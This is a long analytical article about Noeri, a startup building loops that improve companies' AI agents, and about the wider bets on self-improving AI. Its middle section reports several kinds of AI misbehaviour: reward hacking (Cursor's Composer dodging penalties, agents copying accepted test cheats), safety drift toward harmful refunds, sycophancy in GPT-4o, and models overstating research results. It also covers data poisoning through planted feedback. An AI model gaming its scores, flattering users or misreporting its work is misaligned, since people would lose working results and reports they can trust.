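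None of the three kinds requires many models. Different prompts could steer one model to many different policies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes a view that ordinary training may already be compatible with the Overton kind, since longer answers tend to include a few perspectives. Choi has also co-developed a system that uses several models, Modular Pluralism (2024), in which a general model consults smaller ones, each trained on the writing of a different community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to give the range of views by itself. This research makes a good case for AI that reflects many values, but it leaves open whether that requires many AIs, let alone many owners.

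### How alike are the models?

The case for many AIs depends on whether they would differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues, including senior author Choi, tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) with requests that have no single right answer. They collected 26,070 such requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety, and the paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models.

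To compare two answers, the team used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Similarity is 1 when the lists point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine words. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. When the 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most compared it to a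 river.

The team did not settle the cause, but another of its results suggests one. The team collected 31,250 human ratings, 25 for each item, and found that the programs that score answers during training agreed less with people when several answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. Training on such scores could teach a model to prefer one answer where people would have accepted many.

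In September 2026, other Stanford researchers challenged the measurements. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone, which raises their similarity even if the ideas differ. The original paper had compared its figures with answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues took the original answers and measured pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the ideas in two ways, once with an AI that read the answers and once by grouping similar embeddings:

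| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (AI's sorting) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all answers from one model | – | 61% |

Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but a two- to threefold gap remains. The last row is from *Artificial Hivemind* and uses a setting meant to increase variety.

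The re-examination also supported the finding about the river, which appeared in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained. They disputed only the claim that the answers fell into two groups, river and weaver, because weaving appeared in just 3.3% of the original answers. Jiang and colleagues' paper now instead describes two visible regions in a chart, and calls the unrelated requests a reference for scale.

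Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests from online workers, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

Changing the instructions helped a little. When the prompt told the models to be a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

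### Shared mistakes

For a company, it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

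To see how this affects the founders' argument, suppose a hundred wholesalers each have an AI with a 5% chance of missing a new kind of invoice fraud. If they all use the same AI, there is a 95% chance that no firm loses money and a 5% chance that every firm does. If they use a hundred unrelated AIs, about five firms lose money. The average is five firms in both cases, so variety doesn't reduce the expected damage, but it prevents all the firms from failing at once and leaves about ninety-five that can notice the fraud and warn the rest.

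Now suppose the hundred AIs are all specialised versions of one base model, and 4 of the 5 percentage points come from a fault in that base. The fraud still has a 4% chance of getting past all of them. If the firms were divided equally among three base models whose faults were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would drop to 0.04³, or about one in 16,000. The chance of at least one failing, and letting the fraud past at least a third of the firms, would be 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. The number of base models matters far more here than the number of specialised AIs built on them. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that the faults of different bases are related, so one in 16,000 is much too low.

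Noeri's customers would also share its loop. If the software tends to miss a certain kind of failure in customers' logs, every customer's AI may keep that failure, however different the businesses are. The founders' argument would be stronger if Noeri built different customers' AIs on unrelated base models, but it hasn't said whether it will.

A company can measure how often two models make the same mistakes. If each gets 20 of the same 200 invoices wrong, they would share about two mistakes by chance alone. If they share twelve, the second model would catch only eight of the first one's errors and may not be worth paying for as a check.

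### Many agents or many owners?

The most ambitious argument for having many AIs comes from people at Google, which also sells frontier models. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, propose that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They say good orchestration can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter. The governance adviser Mark Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes them as placing the intelligence of such a network in its "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms".

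Two of them had given the historical reasoning in March in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. The three expect AI to develop the same way, and want its designers to borrow from courts and markets, where a role such as judge has fixed duties whoever fills it.

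ToolOrchestra gives this idea some support, since a small model there got better results by directing others. But one company can own a whole society of agents, as Google would if it ran a thousand copies of Gemini in different roles. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between several points of view within a single answer, and that strengthening this debate makes them more accurate. If a single model can produce that disagreement, customers don't need the ownership Noeri is selling to get this benefit of having many AIs.

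### The case for a few

A general model also has advantages that a collection of company-owned AIs can't easily match. An invoice layout that the wholesaler sees once a year may be routine in another trade, so a model trained on text from every trade has probably seen it many times. When the maker of a general model corrects a fault, every customer gets the correction, whereas specialised AIs might each need a separate repair, and some of the firms that own them might never hear about the fault.

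General models may also keep improving faster than anyone can build specialised ones. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that progress towards superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of people, might continue to accelerate. If it does, a company's own model could be out of date soon after it is finished. Noeri could start again from a better open-weight model, but only while someone keeps releasing them. Its lead investor, Menlo, also has a stake in Anthropic, so it stands to gain whether specialised or general models do better.

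### Power and oversight

The best argument for many owners is about who controls AI, and it holds regardless of whose AI makes fewer mistakes. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite. Koralus (2025) argues in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that people will need AI to cope with complicated decisions, but that whoever controls the AI can arrange the choices it presents to them. A company that relies on one supplier's model is exposed in the same way, and it depends on the supplier's prices and priorities however good the model is.

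Noeri's version of ownership reduces that dependence most for the companies that buy it. The wholesaler would depend somewhat less on OpenAI, but its clerks and the builders who email it would still be dealing with an AI whose aims someone else had set.

Spreading AI widely also makes oversight harder. Regulators can inspect half a dozen frontier developers, and the maker of a closed model can watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous version, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of companies have downloaded. Noeri adds little to this danger, since anyone can already download the models it starts from, but a world of countless AIs would need many more people who know how to check them. Evans and colleagues would have AIs do some of the checking. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software. That only works if the auditor doesn't share the blind spots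 of the system it audits, which again depends on how different the base models are.

Systems built from many models also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. Neely argues that a regulator can't inspect a changing set of models and tools, but can ask who designed the orchestration and what it is allowed to do. If the wholesaler's agent pays a fraudulent invoice, DeepSeek, Noeri and the clerk who approved the last change could each blame another. Neely wants every company to name one executive who is accountable for the whole system, and asks who would know first if the system changed its own configuration overnight. Under Noeri's rules, the person who approves each change should know first.

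## What can go wrong when a working system changes itself?

The person who approves a change may know exactly what is changing and still miss the harm it causes. Most of the failures that researchers and AI companies have documented can happen without an attacker. They start with ordinary work, a slightly wrong score, or a customer's thumbs-up.

### Good scores for bad work

Suppose the plumbing wholesaler scores its support agent on how many customer requests, or tickets, it closes. A careful answer solves 70% of builders' problems, but only half of the builders write back to confirm, so half of the tickets stay open. The agent could also send a stock reply and close the ticket at once:

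| | Careful answer | Stock reply, then close |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 50% | 100% |
| Problems solved | 70% | 20% |

If a few attempts happen to close tickets early, reinforcement learning will make the system do so more often, and the wholesaler's charts will show an improvement. This is reward hacking, or raising a measured score without doing the job it is meant to measure. A better score would count a ticket as solved only if the builder doesn't write about the same order again within two weeks. But that also rewards replies that make builders give up, so a clerk should still read a random sample of closed tickets.

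Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had this problem in a live product. It retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two examples. Cursor used to discard any training example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. The model could therefore avoid a bad score on a hard task by making an invalid request, and training made such requests more common. Part of the score depended on the code the model edited, so the model could also avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit. It made fewer and fewer edits until staff noticed the decline in their monitoring. Cursor now counts invalid requests as failures and has changed how it scores edits.

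Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

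Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheating submission that the check had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then had the cheat in their record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if the check hadn't already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. Vaid suggests that agents treat the label as permission and that the record also gives them a method that works.

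These percentages don't show how often an office agent would cheat. Every task was a programming problem with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which its record contained an accepted cheat. But the models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so a customer can't avoid the problem just by never retraining.

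Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the wholesaler, that would mean keeping a closed ticket out of the agents' shared examples until a separate check confirms that the builder got help.

### Safety drift

An agent can also become less cautious while it gets better at its job. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent that stored past conversations and their customer ratings. Its behaviour on test requests was stable for most of the first 60 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund request and got a high rating. With that example in memory, the agent began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply.

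In a larger test, the team wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each came with a history in which a harmful shortcut had earned good ratings. Seven models took the harmful option in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the history. Telling them to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the average to 51.4%. The models tested are now old, and real logs would probably mislead a model less often than histories written to do so.

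Changes to other parts of an agent had similar effects. After one coding agent stored lessons from ordinary programming work, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, software searched for a better sequence of steps for programming tasks, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning sequence looked harmless because it only wrote three answers and combined them. But the combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

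The models also made tools from unsafe code. When the team hid malicious code in popular free programs, the best model refused only 7.3% of the time to turn those programs into tools. Telling it to check for safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%.

Training the weights can also weaken refusals, because refusing is another old skill that new training can damage. The size of the effect is less clear. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics problems alone caused a substantial loss of safety in two models. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found a smaller effect after training small models on healthcare, law and finance. Among the models with prior safety training, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 3.3 percentage points on average and by 10.3 at most. None of the three remedies in the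 study reduced this share, and mixing safety examples into the training data raised it by 9.6 points.

Reading the training data isn't enough to tell whether it will make a model less safe. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Safety Offset Learning* that specially written examples can substantially weaken a model's refusals even when a content filter finds nothing harmful in them. Ordinary harmless examples had a much smaller effect.

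The best safeguard is to run the same safety tests after every change and compare the results with those of both the original version and the previous one. For the wholesaler, the tests could include requests for another customer's address or for a change to a supplier's bank details. Suppose the original agent refuses 198 of 200 such requests, and after each monthly update it refuses two fewer. Each drop is small, but after a year the agent refuses only 174.

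### Biased and planted feedback

People sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal probably weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Several other changes in the update may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

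Someone can also plant feedback on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a single user could do with only prompts and votes. They trained a model with seven billion weights on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them planted. On two-choice questions about an invented animal, the model then chose the false claim up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. Its general knowledge score hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

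Adding honest feedback didn't help much. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 genuine ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the genuine ratings don't cancel the planted ones because the genuine ones concern other subjects. The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing between two, and false facts mostly disappeared unless the attacker supplied thousands of ratings. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions.

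A valve maker that wanted the wholesaler's agent to recommend its products would have a reason to try this. Since the number of planted ratings matters more than their share of the total, the wholesaler could limit how many ratings each account can submit. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to plant 100 ratings. The limit would cost the wholesaler almost nothing, though the study didn't test it.

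### Private details in the weights

A model can also memorize personal information during training and later reveal it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put email addresses and phone numbers into training data between one and 50 times each. They then gave each trained model the text preceding each detail and checked whether it produced the rest. For two of the four models, ten copies were enough to recover at least half of the details. The third model needed 50 copies. The fourth, which Google had trained from the start with a privacy method, never produced as many as half of the details.

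Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the weights and adds random noise to each training step. When Noor and colleagues used it for their own fine-tuning, their attacks recovered nothing from any of the models, though some of the models performed worse on their tasks. The mathematical guarantee covers a single example, so it is much weaker for a phone number that appears 50 times. The result is therefore good evidence that the method stops these attacks, but a better attack might still work.

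Removing duplicates would help, but it isn't enough. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a detail appeared did little to predict whether it leaked. That study used the frequencies already in its data, while Noor and colleagues set them deliberately. A builder's number that appears only twice may still leak.

Information can also leak within the company. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that a model trained on several departments' records can reveal restricted information to anyone who uses it. If the wholesaler trained one model on payroll and supplier emails, a warehouse worker might learn a manager's salary from the model. The simplest precaution is to keep such details out of the training data and in a searchable file, where normal access rights still apply.

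### Is human approval enough?

A reviewer can understand a new sentence in a prompt by reading it, but not a change to the model's weights. Each weight affects many unrelated answers, and every answer depends on billions of weights, so no single weight contains a rule such as "subtract delivery charges". The reviewer can find out what the new weights do only by running the model.

Approving new weights is therefore only as reliable as the tests used. Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and the company relied on the measured results and released the update. It has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

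A test can also miscount. Paramkusham's scoring program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". An early version missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, which made one model look several times less safe than it was.

Human reviewers can also run short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

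| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This partly answers the worry about thin review, since many bad changes should have shown up in those figures. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss outages, undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. Programmers also have automatic tests that fail visibly, whereas an agent that gradually starts approving too many refunds may not trigger any alarm.

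A high volume of proposed changes could hurt an improvement loop more than those results suggest. As an invented example, suppose one proposed change in 20 is harmful. A reviewer who gets five a week and studies them carefully might catch 80% of the harmful ones and let through two or three a year. If the same person gets 50 a week, skims them and catches only 20%, 104 harmful changes get through a year. A customer should therefore limit how many proposals the software can make and save the reviewer's time for changes to weights, payments and refunds.

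### Slow releases and a way back

Since some harmful changes will pass, companies also limit the damage. In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of the work before it gets the rest. Suppose a change makes the wholesaler's returns agent mishandle 1% of its 300 daily emails, and complaints take a week to arrive. By then, a full release would affect about 21 builders, while a release to a tenth of the traffic would affect about two. A staged release that lasted only a day would achieve little here, because the complaints would not have arrived yet.

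OpenAI's experience shows that a quick reversal helps, but a short release can put a faulty model in front of everyone before anyone recognises the problem. The company began releasing its flattering model on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and starting on Monday they restored the old version in about 24 hours.

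Restoring old weights may not undo a bad change if the agent has a memory. If Shao and colleagues' customer service agent went back to an earlier model but kept its record of the well-rated refund, it could make the same mistake again. To avoid this, the wholesaler would need to save the weights, prompts, tools and memory together as one dated version, though restoring that version would not recover refunds already paid.

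A fixed set of tests catches faults that someone has anticipated. Cursor runs its own set before each release, but it found the drop in edits by monitoring the model's training and behaviour. In a comparison with real users, its retraining method reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, so frequent updates can be worth the trouble. The companies' own accounts show that a rollback can end an incident within days, but not how many incidents the tests prevented.

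### Who is responsible under EU law?

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers. A provider is, broadly, a company that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have further duties, such as evaluating safety and reporting incidents.

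A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

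Hardly any of Noeri's customers would come close. A common estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

If the wholesaler trains a model with eight billion weights on 15 million tokens, it uses about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower fallback threshold is about 46,000 times as high. A threshold based on computation makes sense for deciding who has in effect built a new model, but it is a poor guide to danger because a very small training run can weaken a model's refusals.

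The system's use may matter more than how much computation went into changing it. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants and judging whether people can get credit. If the wholesaler turned its email agent into a tool for ranking applicants, even with very little computation, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need risk management, detailed records and human oversight. The rules requiring these take effect later than those for general-purpose models.

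The Act also covers high-risk systems that keep learning. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. This rule suits a system that adjusts a few known settings better than one that can rewrite its prompts, build tools and train new models. A bank that used Noeri's loop for credit decisions would have to define in advance what the loop may change, and hold any proposed change outside those limits until someone had reassessed the system.

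## How does the $110 million compare with other bets on self-improving AI?

Noeri's $110 million is a lot of money for a company six months old, but most of the other 2026 rounds for self-improving AI were several times larger. Mirendil, a San Francisco startup that builds AI to do AI research, announced $1 billion four days before Noeri's launch. Discovery Loop, whose chief executive is Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, announced $1.2 billion sixteen days after it. These are the main rounds:

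| Company | Founders | Date | Amount | Valuation | What is to improve what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricursive Intelligence | Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini | January | $300 million (press reports) | $4 billion (press reports) | AI designs better chips, which train better AI |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, Rohan Anil | Founded in March | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | AI automates the company's own research |
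| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | April | $1.1 billion | About $5 billion (press reports) | A model learns from its own trial and error |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher and seven others | May | $650 million | $4.65 billion | AI does the research that improves AI |
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur, Harsh Mehta and two others | June | $200 million | $1 billion | Agents build new models, for Mirendil and its customers |
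| Mirendil | The same | November | $1 billion | About $5 billion (press reports) | The same |
| River AI | Igor Babuschkin | August | $1.1 billion | Over $1 billion | A training service improves a customer's model |
| Noeri | Yejin Choi, Carlos Guestrin | November | $110 million | Undisclosed | A loop improves a customer's agents |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | December | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | Agents improve the company's models and software |

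Some of these figures are better sourced than others. Dean (2026) announced Discovery Loop's amount himself in *Our Seed Round*, and Reuters' *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026) gives the same figure. Mirendil (2026) announced its $1 billion but no valuation. The $5 billion valuation comes from the Wall Street Journal, which cited people familiar with the deal, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). Early press reports said Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion for Core Automation, but they don't show that he raised it.

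### What the $5 billion count includes

Xiaofanzhuo, a Chinese startup outlet, estimated in October that investors had put more than $3 billion into recursive self-improvement in six months, and more than $5 billion since January. The article, Huxiu's *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), calls the count incomplete and does not itemise it.

The six-month figure is easy to reconstruct. The total reaches $2.95 billion with Ineffable's $1.1 billion, the roughly $1 billion that Discovery Loop had reportedly raised by then, Recursive's $650 million and Mirendil's first $200 million. Chaoyan, a three-month-old, Beijing-backed startup, adds nearly 400 million yuan ($60 million). The other $2 billion, from January to April, is harder to trace, though Ricursive's round would explain part of it.

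The count was out of date when Noeri launched, because it predates Mirendil's $1 billion. It also seems to leave out River AI, whose $1.1 billion would have raised the six-month total above $4 billion. A different Chinese tally, from August, came to just over $1 billion for seven companies. These totals depend heavily on what counts as self-improvement, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

### One name for two aims

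In *本周AI项目推荐*, the August article with the smaller total, Fan (樊, 2026) strictly defines recursive self-improvement as an AI improving the method of making the next AI, which inherits the improvement and can therefore make a still better successor. Fan writes that no company has achieved this. People also use the term loosely for a model that corrects its own answers, a model whose makers keep training it, or software that tunes an agent's prompts and tools. Almost every company that builds agents meets this looser definition.

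Discovery Loop, Recursive Superintelligence and Core Automation are aiming at self-improving AI in the strict sense, AI that does AI research. Noeri instead advertises that it will "improve the AI you run". If it improves the plumbing wholesaler's invoice agent, that agent doesn't then build a better improvement loop for Noeri.

Mirendil is one of the research companies, though it also wants outside customers. Its founders came from Anthropic, where Mehta started an effort to automate AI research. They want to sell what the big labs build for their own use. Neyshabur calls the product "AI for AI for science". According to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026), a university biology lab without a machine learning team could use the product to build a model of drug targets.

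Noeri and Mirendil could compete for the same customer, such as a biology lab with ten years of unpublished protein measurements. Mirendil would supply agents that design and train a new model on those measurements, with a scientist deciding what to try. Noeri would more likely start with the agents the lab already runs and train a specialised model only if that proved worthwhile. The lab would own any model that either company trained, but Mirendil would also learn how to run AI research better, which is its main business.

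Noeri's closest rivals are companies that adapt open-weight models for customers, and they have raised more money too. Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI with Elon Musk, started River AI in April. It fine-tunes open-weight models for businesses, using LoRA and reinforcement learning. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), an article by the data company IT Juzi, reports that a training job takes 15 to 20 minutes on River's service and costs a quarter to a half as much as the closed alternatives. Babuschkin argues that AI should belong to the people who use it rather than the lab that trained it, which is close to the message on Noeri's home page.

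River AI, with about 20 staff, raised ten times as much as Noeri. In China, Naive.ai raised more than $500 million within half a year for further training of open-weight models and for agents. Thinking Machines, the maker of Tinker, raised about $2 billion in 2025. All of these companies can train a model, so if Noeri has an advantage over them, it is in finding out what a customer's system needs.

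### Why AI research might speed itself up, or not

The large funding rounds make sense if automated research produces models that speed up further research. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to build a model, all of that time is researchers' work, and each new model halves the work needed for the next one. The generations would then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, so an endless series of them would fit into two years.

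Now suppose that researchers' work takes only 6 of the 12 months, and the lab spends the other 6 waiting for computers to finish experiments and training runs. Halving the work each time gives generations of 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months, which approach 6 months but never go below it. AI can't make this lab more than twice as fast unless it also finds ways for the lab to use less computing.

A lot therefore depends on what limits research. Yang (杨, 2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* that Mirendil thinks the limit is moving from skilled staff to computing power, data and researchers' judgement. If that's right, a company with few people and many chips can do well, but the speed-up will be less explosive than in the first example.

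The best evidence of a speed-up comes from a large lab. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

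That is a big effect, and METR is independent of Anthropic. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The estimate also covers people and AI working together at a company with an enormous supply of chips, so it is weak evidence of how a startup with 43 staff would do, or how AI would do alone.

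Epoch AI, a research group, tested AI working with much less help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their scores are hard to interpret because they had already been exposed to the human method.

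The results are compatible because AI can speed up writing code, running experiments and fixing errors, which take up much of a researcher's week, without having any good new ideas. But the strict version of recursive self-improvement also needs those ideas, and Epoch AI's result is discouraging on that point. The result covers only one task, and models are changing quickly, so I would not read it as a lasting limit.

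Mirendil's account of its first model is the most detailed evidence from a startup. One researcher and a set of AI agents trained Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion weights, in three and a half months. The computing cost less than $10 million, including experiments, agents' tokens and data processing. The team started from an empty code repository and used only public data, without distillation. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher chose what to try, decided which results to trust and stepped in when necessary.

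Mirendil tested how well Mirendil-Base predicted code from seven repositories it had not trained on. Its average score was second only to that of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and ahead of base models from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Zhipu. This is impressive for one person's project. But the test favoured Mirendil-Base because it specialises in code and the others don't. Predicting code is also easier than finishing a programming job, and Mirendil gives no comparison with the same researcher working without agents. Zimubang's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (字母榜, 2026) doubts that the project lowered the barrier to training such a model by much.

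The team doesn't claim to have achieved autonomous self-improvement. That would require Mirendil's own models to do the agents' work and build a better successor. Lor, the company's research platform, can also use Claude, GPT and Gemini, according to Zhidongxi's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (智东西, 2026). As long as other companies' models do much of the work, Mirendil's progress depends partly on improvements in those models.

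Discovery Loop has published less. Dean reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and a team "at least 10x as productive per person" as others he has seen. He doesn't define a loop, say what share of them led to an improvement or say how he measures productivity.

Fan ranks the startups by how hard it is to fool the check on their results, which is a good way to assess such claims. INT21 has AI write the low-level programs that run on graphics chips, and a timer shows whether a new one is faster. On one NVIDIA chip, its version of an operation from Kimi ran 1.24 to 1.59 times as fast as the experts' version. rekursiv.ai, which automates experiments, trained a model to judge answers to a reasoning test. It reported that the judge improved a great deal on the training examples but made results 2 points worse on new ones. The check on a customer's invoices falls somewhere between a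 timer and an AI judge, because a clerk can establish the right answer but needs five minutes each time.

### What $110 million buys

Noeri hasn't published a budget, so this estimate assumes that a researcher costs $700,000 a year, including salary, taxes and office space, and that renting an NVIDIA H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour. The field's top researchers earn far more, and newer chips cost more per hour but do more work.

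| How Noeri divides the money | Researcher-years | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All on people | 157 | 0 |
| Half and half | 79 | 22 million |
| All on computing | 0 | 44 million |

The even split would pay for about 40 researchers and roughly 1,250 chips running continuously for two years. If chips cost $5 an hour, it would pay for half as many chips. Rental rates were falling in early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, and lower rates would let Noeri rent more chips for the same money.

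Noeri's $110 million is too little to compete with the big labs at training general models, but it would cover the computing for eleven models like Mirendil-Base at the cost Mirendil gives. Mirendil has signed a multi-year computing contract with Google Cloud worth more than $100 million, which is about the size of Noeri's whole round.

Noeri can manage with less money because it starts from models that other companies have already trained. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights on 15 million tokens, as in the earlier wholesaler example, takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in half an hour, for a little over a dollar. Testing costs more, at $3,400 if the loop tries 100 changes on 1,700 cases each and each case costs two cents. The large DeepSeek model that Noeri usually starts from would cost more to train, but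 even a bill ten times as high would be small for a company with a big invoice department.

Staff are the main expense. A researcher who spends three months on one customer costs $175,000 at the assumed rate, and 40 researchers working that way could serve 160 customers a year. If the software can diagnose a customer's problems by itself, the same staff could serve thousands. The number of customers Noeri can serve with $110 million therefore depends mostly on how much of the work it has automated.

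### What the investors want

Menlo Ventures raised $3 billion in June, according to its law firm, Cooley (*Menlo Ventures Raises $3 Billion for AI*, 2026). One fund, Menlo Ventures XVII, backs companies in their first two main rounds, and another, Menlo Inflection IV, backs larger companies that are growing quickly. If Menlo supplied $50 million of Noeri's round, which is only a guess, it spent less than 2% of the new money and could afford to lose it all.

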